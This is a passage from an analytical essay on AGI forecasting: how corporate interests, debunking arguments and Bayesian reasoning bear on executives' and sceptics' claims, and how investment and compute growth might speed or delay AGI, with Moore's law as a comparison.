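This reply works against vague announcements but not against someone who has fixed a definition, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. It also limits what sceptics can say. If the term "AGI" is too vague for a score to confirm that AGI has been achieved, it is also too vague for anyone to declare AGI infeasible. A sceptic who makes both claims has to specify which definition of AGI she means.

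The second reply is that a trend in capability need not be a trend towards AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus liked to quote his brother Stuart, who said that confusing the two was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get steadily higher, but it can't reach the moon by climbing trees. Likewise, a model might keep improving at well-defined tasks without ever being able to learn from years of experience or decide which questions are worth asking.

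The reply that current methods may have a ceiling is strongest when a sceptic names an ability she thinks they can't produce, because other people can then design a test for it. Hassabis, who expects AGI soon, has named memory and continual learning, and Wolf has named the ability to challenge received ideas. If models still can't do these things in a few years while their other scores rise, the sceptics will have much better evidence for a ceiling than they have now. If models pass each proposed ceiling soon after someone names it, there will be more reason to doubt the next one, though a real ceiling might still exist higher up.

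We can't tell from the trend alone which of these will happen. But it somewhat weakens the position of sceptics who haven't named a ceiling, because someone could just as easily have warned in 2020, before most of the progress took place, that progress might stop.

### Climate science and "post-truth"

Latour was worried about critique in 2004 because a Republican strategist, Frank Luntz, had advised his party to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty and human labour goes into making a scientific fact, and he was alarmed that people were using what looked like the same argument against evidence that could save lives. He argued that scholars should get closer to facts by studying everything people need to establish and maintain them. He did not want anyone to conclude that a fact was weak just because people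 had worked to produce it.

Both sides can apply this history to AGI. Someone worried about advanced AI might say that sceptics who stress uncertainty are helping governments delay regulation, as Luntz did. Belsunces Gonçalves instead cites Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of how corporations manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate change, and argues that the companies promoting AGI also profit from uncertainty.

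Both comparisons are limited. By 2004 climate scientists had measurements of past warming, an established physical theory of its cause and broad agreement that people were responsible. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about AGI. Oil companies also gained from doubt about warming, whereas AI companies can gain from belief in AGI. But readers make the mistake that worried Latour if they doubt AGI only because companies, engineers and investors have worked to make people believe in it.

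In 2017, after the election of Donald Trump, some commentators blamed STS for helping to create a "post-truth" age. Sheila Jasanoff and Hilton Simmet replied in *No Funeral Bells* that politics had never simply followed the facts. They argued that the facts governments use depend on earlier choices about whose experience matters and which questions are open to debate. They proposed requiring governments to explain who produced a public fact, what concerns prompted it, and what opportunity others had to object.

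Other sociologists of science were less sure that their field was blameless. Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Martin Weinel wrote in the same year that, whether or not STS had helped to cause post-truth politics, the two clearly resembled each other.

Jasanoff and Simmet's proposal is a good one for AGI. A minister who quotes METR's time horizons should be able to say that a nonprofit produced them, mostly from software tasks, and that nobody yet knows how well they apply to other work. A sceptic who quotes the 76% should be able to say that the AAAI asked about scaling, not dates. These explanations help people understand what the figures mean. They don't show whether the figures are accurate, and Jasanoff and Simmet don't claim that they do.

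### Are readers left unprepared?

Whether scepticism does harm depends on how likely a reader must think AGI is before it makes sense to prepare. Suppose a ministry can spend £50 million on a plan that would prevent £1 billion of losses if AGI arrived by 2030, but would otherwise be useless. The expected saving is £1 billion multiplied by the probability that AGI arrives by then, so the plan is worth its cost when that probability is more than 5%.

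A minister should pay for the plan whether she thinks the chance is 40% or 10%, so an essay that moved her from the higher figure to the lower would leave her just as well prepared. But she might cancel the plan if an essay persuaded her that AGI was a myth. In this example, the fourth claim has some force against authors who write that AGI is infeasible or an illusion, but very little against those who write that it probably isn't imminent.

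The AI Now Institute raises the opposite concern to Roose and Newton's. It argues that waiting for AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems that already affect people. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who played down the climate impact of data centres, saying that people weren't organised to solve climate change anyway. According to AI Now, he was counting on AGI to solve it. A government that also counted on AGI would be unprepared if AGI came late or was bad at solving political problems.

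Showing that sceptical writing leaves people unprepared would require comparing what its readers do with what other people do. Many sceptics do recommend preparations, though for different dangers. Hanna and Bender want people to ask which social problems the promise of AGI hides, and Salvaggio wants policymakers to set specific goals for AI and consult the people it affects. These measures would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2028. A government that had followed them would know more about how AI affects its welfare offices, but it might still have no plan for a system that could do the work of most of its civil servants.

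## What interests and framing show about whether a claim is true

Some findings about how AGI is promoted would hold whether or not AGI ever arrived. Barkett aims for such findings when he compares Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how the essays give the two chief executives authority over the future, and which alternatives the essays leave out. He says he isn't arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AGI will mean.

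### Two essays and four rhetorical operations

Altman published his essay in September 2024 and Amodei published his the following month. Altman's is about 1,000 words and reads like a prophecy. Amodei's is ten times as long and closer in tone to a scientific paper, with many qualifications. Barkett chose two texts of the same kind to avoid comparing, for example, a letter to shareholders with testimony to Congress. He uses critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading in which the analyst asks what a text includes and omits, how its wording frames the subject, and how its claims relate to the author's position. He finds four rhetorical operations in both essays.

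In the *self-exemption move*, an author distances himself from grand prophecies and then makes one. Amodei says he is put off by people who talk about AGI like prophets leading their followers to salvation, and then predicts that most diseases will be defeated and the human lifespan will double. Barkett asks whether the disclaimer narrows any of the claims that follow it, as ordinary caution would, and concludes that it doesn't.

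*Teleological naturalisation* makes AGI look like the next stage of history, when particular companies and investors are deciding to build it. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age, the Industrial Age and then the Intelligence Age. He sums up decades of disputed and expensive research as "deep learning worked".

In *qualified acknowledgment*, a writer admits a problem but keeps the same prediction. Altman mentions the effect on jobs, then says that nobody today wants to be a lamplighter. Amodei lists five things that could hold AI back, including the slowness of the physical world and a lack of data, but still expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years.

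*Implicit indispensability* makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, and neither essay presents another institution that might lead the way to the same future.

The omissions are the firmest of these findings, because anyone can search the essays for a mention of revenue. The other findings depend more on the analyst's judgement. "Deep learning worked" is true, though it leaves out a great deal. An author who considers a problem and decides that people can overcome it may be right. Whether Amodei's five limits should have made his predictions more modest depends partly on biology, so a close reading of his essay isn't enough to settle it.

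Barkett expects some readers to see the essays only as signals to investors and regulators. On that reading, talk of inevitability keeps the company's valuation high, and talk of curing disease makes strict regulation less likely. He considers this reading incomplete, though not wrong, because it assumes that the executives' interests were fixed before they wrote. He thinks an executive who writes such an essay also helps to create a new role for himself as the steward of humanity's technological future, along with the interests that come with it. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays were only public relations, but if they help to create authority, he thinks governments also need forums where the companies have to argue openly as commercial parties.

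His main evidence is that the two essays are so alike. The companies compete and have different cultures, which gives them reasons to offer different visions, so he infers that the essays' shared structure comes partly from the position both companies occupy. He accepts that imitation, coordination and market pressure may also have contributed. But he pays little attention to the possibility that both men had seen similar results and drawn similar conclusions. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the two had watched many of the same experiments. Two essays aren't enough to separate these explanations, but researchers could also examine essays by people who expect AGI soon and don't run a company. If those writers use the same four operations, a chief executive's position can't be the whole explanation.

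Barkett has no data on audiences, so he can show only that the essays omit alternatives, which readers may already know about.

### Questions that would remain if AGI arrived

A correct forecast about AGI would be a reason to take the forecaster's next one seriously, but it wouldn't entitle him to make other people's decisions. If AGI arrived in 2028 and started curing diseases as quickly as Amodei predicted, people would still have to decide who gets the treatments first, what they cost, and who may switch the system off. Amodei also projects that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's present income per person within a decade, and Barkett points out that the people who are supposed to benefit had no part in writing the plan. Even if the projection came true, Kenya's parliament could still object to the terms on which the technology had arrived.

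The same questions would remain if AGI never arrived. A government might have postponed a law or approved a power station because it expected AGI, and somebody would still have gained from that decision.

The question of lost options is harder to separate from the facts about AI. Barkett says the essays leave out futures in which AGI develops more slowly or under different institutions. But to show that readers have lost something as a result, he would need evidence that those futures were possible. For example, whether a public laboratory could have built the same systems depends on what they cost and how hard they are to build.

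### The genetic fallacy

Readers of studies of interests sometimes commit the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as reaching a conclusion about a claim solely from its origin. They conclude that AGI probably isn't near because AI companies profit when people believe it is.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) illustrates the mistake with a speculation about Karl Marx. Marx may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing, and somebody suggested that this was the source of his views on alienation. Even if it was, anyone who wants to reject those views has to find a flaw in Marx's reasons for them. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. *The Genetic Fallacy* points out that experiments have since confirmed the structure so well that how he thought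 of it no longer matters.

But a belief's origin is sometimes relevant. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. If he then learned that he had confused two friends, this fact about the belief's origin ought to make him less confident.

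How much a claim's origin matters depends on what other evidence there is. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) argues that the psychological origins of belief in God would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible evidence that God exists, but that there is none. The same principle applies to claims about AI. If a company says its model has proved a theorem, and an automatic checker confirms the proof, nobody needs to ask what the company hoped to gain. If its chief executive says AGI will arrive by 2028, no such check exists, so readers have to rely partly on her judgement and her interests matter much more.

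### A debunking argument, premise by premise

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that someone's belief is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with whether it is true. Kahane divides such arguments into two premises. The causal premise gives the explanation of the belief, and the epistemic premise adds that beliefs formed in this way don't track the truth. Applied to an executive's forecast, the argument might run:

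1. The executive says that AGI is near.
2. She says so because her company gains when people believe it.
3. She would be just as likely to say so if AGI were not near.
4. So her statement is no reason to think that AGI is near.

The second premise is true only if the executive's interest would have led her to say 2028 whatever the test results were, so proving that she would gain is not enough to establish it. Kahane notes that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or arrived at the theory of relativity. His musical limitations are part of the explanation of his belief in the theory, but they don't cast doubt on it. Similarly, the hope of getting rich may explain why the executive went into AI, while test results explain why she now says 2028.

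The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which people who make the argument often leave out. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, explain why it is needed. In one of their examples, Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Then he learns that Alice gives every student an A. Bob would have got the grade whether he was good or not, so Carlos can no longer treat it as evidence that he is. They propose that a justification for a belief loses its force when someone learns that it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. If Carlos had learned only that Alice was fond of Bob, he would have had reason to find out how she grades, but not enough to dismiss the A.

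To support the third premise, a researcher would need to know what the executive says when circumstances change. She could compare the executive's statements after strong results with those after weak ones. She could also look for people who know as much but gain less, such as engineers who have left the company and sold their shares. Much later forecasts from them would support the premise, while similar forecasts would count against it. Demis Hassabis shortened his forecast from 5–10 years to 2–3 years in under a year, so he doesn't always give the same answer. But this doesn't show what he was responding to, because his company's commercial position may have changed over the same months.

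Even when all the premises are true, they don't undermine other reasons to expect AGI. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine that a random cosmic event gives Gabby an unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red. Later she sees plenty of red ones. The cosmic event still explains her belief, but she now has good evidence for it. Likewise, an executive who first believed in AGI because it suited her could have acquired good evidence since.

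The conclusion also applies only to her statement. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" because they can remove a reason to believe something without giving a reason to believe the opposite.

Occasionally, the fact that people hold a belief is evidence that it is true. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes arguments in which the best explanation of why people hold a belief is that it is probably true. If engineers at several companies brought their forecasts forward shortly after trying an unreleased model, the best explanation might be that the model was impressive. A critic could offer another explanation, such as that the companies had just issued new shares to their staff. Both would be arguing from the belief's origin, but neither argument would be fallacious, because other people could check both explanations.

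### An example with numbers

Suppose that a reader starts with a 30% chance that AGI is near, by which she means that a system will meet some agreed definition by the end of 2028. She thinks that a certain executive would say AGI was near with probability 0.95 if it was, and with probability 0.85 if it wasn't. (All these numbers are invented.) When the executive duly says so, the chance becomes

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.880 ≈ 0.32

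or about 32%. The statement hardly matters because the executive would very probably have made it anyway. Its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12.

Now suppose that instead of hearing the executive, the reader sees a test result that is four times as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't. Her starting odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, or about a 63% chance.

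If she decides that the executive would have said the same thing in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should ignore the statement, which returns her estimate to 30%. If she goes below 30% because the executive owns shares, she is treating that financial interest as evidence that AGI is far away.

Learning about a speaker's interests can still make a large difference to a reader who had been too trusting. If she initially put the chance that AGI was near at 30%, and assumed the executive would say so with probability 0.9 if it was true and 0.3 if it wasn't, the executive's statement would raise her estimate to 56%. If she then learned about the executive's incentives and corrected those probabilities to 0.95 and 0.85, her estimate would fall to 32%. An essay about the company's finances could therefore rightly lower her estimate by 24 percentage points, because most of the earlier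 rise was unjustified.

She should end up below 30% in two cases. Her 30% may already reflect years of listening to other executives, in which case she has to remove their influence too. Or the executive may be more likely to call AGI near when it isn't than when it is, which might happen if the company talks about the distant future mainly when its current products disappoint. A critic who relies on this second case should show that the company did talk this way more after bad results.

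If the same pressures would lead ten executives to say that AGI is near, a reader learns little more from all ten than from one. Ten statements would raise her estimate to about 57% if each were independent evidence with a ratio of 1.12, but executives who have the same incentives and read one another's essays are not independent. The same applies to the agreement between Altman and Amodei, whether it came from their position or from what they had both seen.

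### Statements against interest

The executive's silence would have been more informative than her statement. Using the same numbers, the probability that she doesn't call AGI near is 0.05 if it is near and 0.15 if it isn't. If she stays silent when everyone expects her to call it near, the reader's estimate of the probability that AGI is near falls from 30% to 12.5%.

For a similar reason, people give extra weight to statements that seem to harm the speaker. Courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of such statements, on the grounds that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them.

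On 2 July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told employees at an internal meeting that AI agent development over at least the past four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a recording heard by Reuters. Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce in May and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams working on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. The company projected that it would spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected* called the remark a "rare admission" from someone who had invested so much in the technology.

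A rare statement is good evidence only if the speaker was more likely to make it if it was true than if it was false. Zuckerberg was probably more likely to say this if agents really had disappointed him, because he was talking to his staff rather than to investors, and the remark cast doubt on a plan he had approved himself.

A statement that goes against one of a speaker's interests can still serve another, and he had some reasons to make this one. He was explaining why a painful reorganisation had gone badly, and slow technology is a more comfortable explanation than poor management, though he admitted that executives had misjudged the timing. Some of his listeners were worried about losing their jobs and may have been glad to hear that agents weren't improving so fast.

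The remark is fairly good evidence that agents fell short of what Meta's leaders had expected at the start of the year, but much weaker evidence about AGI. By his own account, those leaders had been "super optimistic" when they planned the reorganisation, so agents could have improved quickly and still disappointed them. He also expected Meta to start seeing larger benefits from its AI spending within three to six months. Unlike the disappointment, this forecast didn't go against his interest, so quoting only the disappointment for that reason would give an incomplete account of what he said.

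Critics make concessions too, as Gary Marcus did when he allowed that GPT-6 Astra might meet one or two of his ten criteria for AGI. He conceded very little, but his judgement is more credible than the same judgement from OpenAI because it partly favoured people he had spent years arguing against.

### Tests that companies pay for or choose

Interests can also affect test results. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it the following April.

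The funding was a good reason to ask whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. But the gap between the scores had other possible explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power, the released model differed from the one it had tested in December, and the two sets of problems weren't identical. Knowing who paid helps a reader decide what to investigate, and here the useful step was for someone else to run the test.

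The earlier example shows how much a company's involvement could matter. Suppose the test result had a likelihood ratio of 4 because its probability was 0.8 if AGI was near and 0.2 if it wasn't. The reader then learns that the company tried many configurations and published only the best score, which raises the probability of the result if AGI isn't near to 0.5. The ratio drops to 1.6, so the result raises her probability that AGI is near from 30% to 41% instead of 63%. She should give the result less weight, but it still counts in favour of AGI being near.

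A company can also mislead people with accurate results. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions a juror who knows that each lawyer will look for experts who support her side. The juror may therefore discount an expert's testimony even if he doesn't doubt the expert's honesty. If a company runs 30 benchmarks and reports six, its readers are in the juror's position, and they should ask about the other 24.

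Disappointing results from a company are harder to explain by its interests than impressive ones. OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models, and it is hard to see why it would exaggerate their failures. Still, a low figure can be useful to a company that hopes to report a much higher one next year.

### The interests of sceptics

Sceptics also have careers to protect, and some would enjoy seeing their rivals proved wrong. A professor who has told audiences for ten years that language models are a dead end has personal reasons not to change his mind. He may have written a book saying so, and his friends may think less of him for admitting he was wrong.

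The same arithmetic applies to a skeptic with a book contract. Suppose there is a 0.95 probability that he would say AGI isn't near if it isn't, and a 0.85 probability if it is. When he says so, a reader who started with a 30% estimate that AGI is near should lower it to about 28%. If she discounts his statement entirely, she should return to 30%, and his book contract is no reason to go higher.

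How reliable someone is about AGI depends on how much they would change what they say if the facts changed. An executive usually has far more money at stake than a professor, but this doesn't settle which of them is less reliable. An executive who has spent billions on data centres has a strong motive to talk up AGI, but also to find out whether she is wasting the money. A critic with nothing to gain financially might be so committed to his view that no result could change it.

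Ballantyne sets out what someone needs to dismiss a speaker as biased. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a father at a school music contest insists that his son Aksel played better than Kirsten. Being a parent tends to distort such judgements, so his opinion counts for less. But if he is also a professional judge of music contests, trained to avoid favouritism, his listeners can no longer assume that he is biased. They have to look for things that counteract a bias as well as things that cause one.

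Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, but he has also published ten criteria for AGI, and others could hold him to them if a system met them all. An executive would deserve similar credit if she stated in advance which results would make her push her forecast back.

Ballantyne also warns against assuming that one's own view is correct and concluding that an intelligent opponent who disagrees must have made a mistake because of bias. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss all disagreement on any subject. Sociologists who are sure that AGI is far off and engineers who are sure that it is close might each dismiss the other this way. The rule of symmetry guards against this because it requires the analyst to look for the same kinds of influence on both sides before she knows who is right.

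She may still find the rule hard to follow. Psychologists have found that people notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves, partly because they judge others by their behaviour but look for their own biases through introspection, which doesn't reveal most of them. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the president who ordered it than supporters did. *The Genetic Fallacy* therefore advises people to be suspicious of arguments from origins against beliefs they dislike.

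Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small aircraft at high altitude. A pilot who is short of oxygen often feels that she is thinking clearly, so she can't rule out the danger by how she feels and needs an instrument. A scholar of AGI could get a similar check by asking a colleague to remove the names and employers from a set of forecasts, then judging the arguments before she learns who made them.

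## How expectations of AGI affect whether it is built

An executive's forecast that AGI is near can help bring it nearer, even if the forecast is poor evidence. Investors who believe her put money into her company, and engineers who believe her apply to work there. The company spends the money on computing power and research, which make its models more capable.

Research on AGI as an imaginary bears most directly on whether AGI will arrive when it examines how belief in AGI attracts the money to build it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, makes the first part of this argument. The paper calls AGI infeasible, but it also says that fictions of this kind guide investment and help technologies that don't yet exist come into being. A conclusion about AGI would also require evidence that the belief brings in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere,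 that the money buys computing power, and that more computing power produces the abilities people mean by AGI.

### Merton's bank and a test for prophecies

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. His example was a bank run. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their savings. The withdrawals alarm other depositors, who do the same, and the bank runs out of cash.

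In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) sets two conditions for using the term. The belief has to cause its own fulfilment, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. At least some of the people involved also have to misunderstand this, as depositors do when they conclude after a bank run that the bank was insolvent all along. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs doesn't count their belief as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

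AGI may not meet the second condition, because many of the people who make promises about AI know what the promises are for. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 UK-based specialists, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to persuade funders. This affects only whether the label fits, since a data centre performs the same calculations whether or not its owner understands why he built it.

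The first condition matters more and can be hard to meet, as Biggs shows with one of Merton's own examples. Merton argued that white Americans denied black Americans a good education because they believed them less intelligent, and that the poor schools then produced the poor results. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear. If so, white Americans would have kept the schools as they were even without the belief, and the belief wasn't the cause. Talk of AGI could likewise be an excuse for spending that companies would have wanted to do anyway.

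### From belief to money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It had been valued at $852 billion in March.

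It is much less clear how much of this depends on a belief in AGI. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and unnamed sources told Axios in September 2026 that it was approaching $70 billion. A business growing that quickly would attract investors who had never heard of AGI. Even so, $725 billion is several times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The companies must be counting on far more demand than there is now, but that demand could come from AGI or from many more customers for products like today's.

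A researcher could try to separate the two explanations by finding times when forecasts of AGI changed but sales did not, then checking whether investment changed. The "AI winters" of the mid-1970s and early 1990s are a rough version of this test. In both periods, investors lost trust in AI researchers after grand promises failed, and funding fell, which supports the link between belief and investment.

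Galanos, however, thinks the notion of an AI winter is misleading. AI is a bundle of technologies, and researchers kept improving many of them while funding was low, or there would have been nothing to revive later. He also found that funders strongly influenced what researchers tried to build. Early researchers wanted machines that could think, but funders mostly wanted tools for industry and the military, and over several decades the field defined its aims more narrowly. Promises about thinking machines helped attract money, though much of it funded other work.

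Investment can also continue for a while without any technical progress. After the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% profit in 45 days from buying postal reply coupons cheaply in Italy and exchanging them in the United States. He never tried to do this. He paid early investors their profits with later investors' money, which convinced more people to join. Biggs uses the scheme to show that "this investment yields high returns" can be a self-fulfilling belief until the money stops coming in.

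OpenAI sells real products, so it isn't a Ponzi scheme. But an investor who bought its shares at the March valuation would gain 64% on paper if the company raised money at $1.4 trillion, before anyone knew whether AGI was possible. Such a rise may reflect higher sales, stronger belief in AGI or the expectation that someone else will pay more next year, so it is weak evidence about AGI, though good evidence of confidence in the company.

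### From money to computing power and capability

The evidence for the next link is stronger. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies use some of their computing power for purposes other than training the models they release. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments.

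*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides the best evidence here that computing power raises capability. It estimates how much computing power OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025, and compares this with the time horizons of OpenAI's models. Both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. On its own, this is weak evidence that one caused the other, since many things grew exponentially in those years.

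The researchers also looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had used largely the same algorithms to train models with different amounts of computing power. The relationship between computing power and time horizon was similar in both families. Models trained with ten times as much computing power had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. After the researchers allowed for each family's starting level on each benchmark, this one relationship accounted for 91% of the remaining variation. The figure rose to 95% when they corrected for models whose developers had not used their computing power in the most efficient way.

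Whitfill and his colleagues don't consider their result decisive, because they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. It is still reasonable evidence that more computing power lets models do longer tasks, at least with methods like those of 2024. The weakest step in the argument remains the assumption that being able to do longer tasks will eventually amount to AGI.

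### What a loss of confidence would do

Simple arithmetic gives some idea of how much confidence could matter. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find algorithms that need less of it for the same result. Suppose training compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a. Their product, often called effective compute, then grows by a factor of c × a, and the number of years it takes to grow a millionfold (six orders of magnitude) is

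T = 6 / log₁₀(c × a)

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and T, the time it takes to grow a million-fold, is 6/1.176, or about 5.1 years. If investors lose confidence and training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and T is 6/0.653, or about 9.2 years, which is about four years longer.

The millionfold increase is a round number, and nobody knows whether it would be enough for AGI or far more than enough. The 5-fold growth in compute is at the top of Epoch's range. The 3-fold growth in efficiency is close to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold, but their 95% confidence interval ran from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

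The second calculation also assumes that researchers would go on improving algorithms just as quickly with much less new computing power. Whitfill and his colleagues assume the opposite, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which algorithms work. In their model,

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

where g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_E is the growth rate of the computing power available for experiments, both on a logarithmic scale. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Slowing from 5-fold to 1.5-fold growth cuts the growth rate of compute to about a quarter on this scale. If experiments slow down as much as training does, algorithmic progress also drops to a quarter of its former rate, from 3-fold a year to about 1.3-fold. The millionfold increase then takes 20 years.

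| What happens | Growth in training compute, per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, per year | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence holds | 5-fold | 3-fold | 5.1 |
| Confidence falls, and algorithms improve as before | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 9.2 |
| Confidence falls, and half of algorithmic progress depends on compute | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 12.6 |
| Confidence falls, and all of it does | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 20 |

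The same loss of investor confidence can delay AGI by anywhere from four to fifteen years, depending on how researchers discover algorithms. Even a sociologist who knew exactly when investors would lose confidence couldn't predict the length of the delay without answering that technical question.

Human researchers might make up for some of the missing experiments. When Whitfill and his colleagues added researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing power slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. A much larger exception would be what they call a software-only singularity, which their main model assumes won't happen. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without more hardware. If it happened, investors might lose confidence too late to make much difference.

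One forecast estimates how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AI progress. It uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under these projections, computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems that can complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before growth slows. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delays get longer, and the delay for systems that can do week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

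The dates in this forecast already look too late. It starts from a trend of time horizons doubling about every seven months, but METR's more recent figures suggest a doubling time of three or four months. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, they would have reached about seven hours by March 2026, less than half of what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. One noisy measurement can't refute a model of this kind, and slower growth in computing power could still slow progress from a higher starting point.

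In this forecast, compute growth slows because OpenAI itself didn't expect to keep increasing its spending at the old rate, not because people have stopped believing in AGI. Confidence in AGI can keep spending growing for some time, but not at its current pace for long. If the four largest spenders kept raising their budgets by 77% a year, they would spend about $12.6 trillion in 2031, roughly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year.

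### Moore's law as a shared target

The best-known case of an expectation steering a technology comes from the chip industry. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that this would continue. In a volume edited by Disco and van der Meulen, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip argue that the prediction held so well because companies, scientists and governments judged their own and one another's results by it and directed their work towards the values it predicted. In their view, the way factories make chips cannot alone explain its accuracy.

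A shared target was useful because no company could make an advanced chip alone. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that chipmakers relied on equipment vendors, universities and public research programmes, and that none of them could fully see what the others were doing. A firm that makes machines for printing circuits has to start designing one years before a chipmaker needs it. If both expect components to shrink on the same schedule, the machine will be ready when the chip design is. The industry eventually wrote the schedule into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

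According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore designed his law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel, which he co-founded after leaving Fairchild, could keep up with the law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment, so he and his closest associates promoted it heavily and helped to set up the roadmaps. Moore was making the forecast to help Intel in 1975, but that was not a reason to expect it to fail, since one way it helped Intel was by persuading suppliers to make it come true.

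Moore later said that for a long time he couldn't bring himself to use the term "Moore's law". He became more relaxed about it once it had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as van Gerven quotes him in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* also calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy that engineers had to work hard to keep fulfilling.

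*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* and van Lente and Rip's account agree that the target mattered, but the record of Moore's law may be less impressive than its reputation. Mollick (2006) finds the usual praise for its accuracy misplaced. In the common version he gives, the number of transistors on a chip doubles "every year or two". Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Because this wording covers both outcomes, it is easier to fulfil than a prediction of a single figure.

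AGI is a worse target than Moore's law for coordinating an industry. Anyone could count the transistors on a chip, so suppliers knew what they had to have ready and when. A supplier who hears that AGI will arrive in 2028 learns very little about what to build, because the people who say so disagree about what AGI is. Companies can coordinate more easily on chip orders, megawatts, or goals such as OpenAI's stated aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The expectation of AGI can therefore bring a lot of money into the industry without doing much to organise how people spend it.

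### Models that change what they describe

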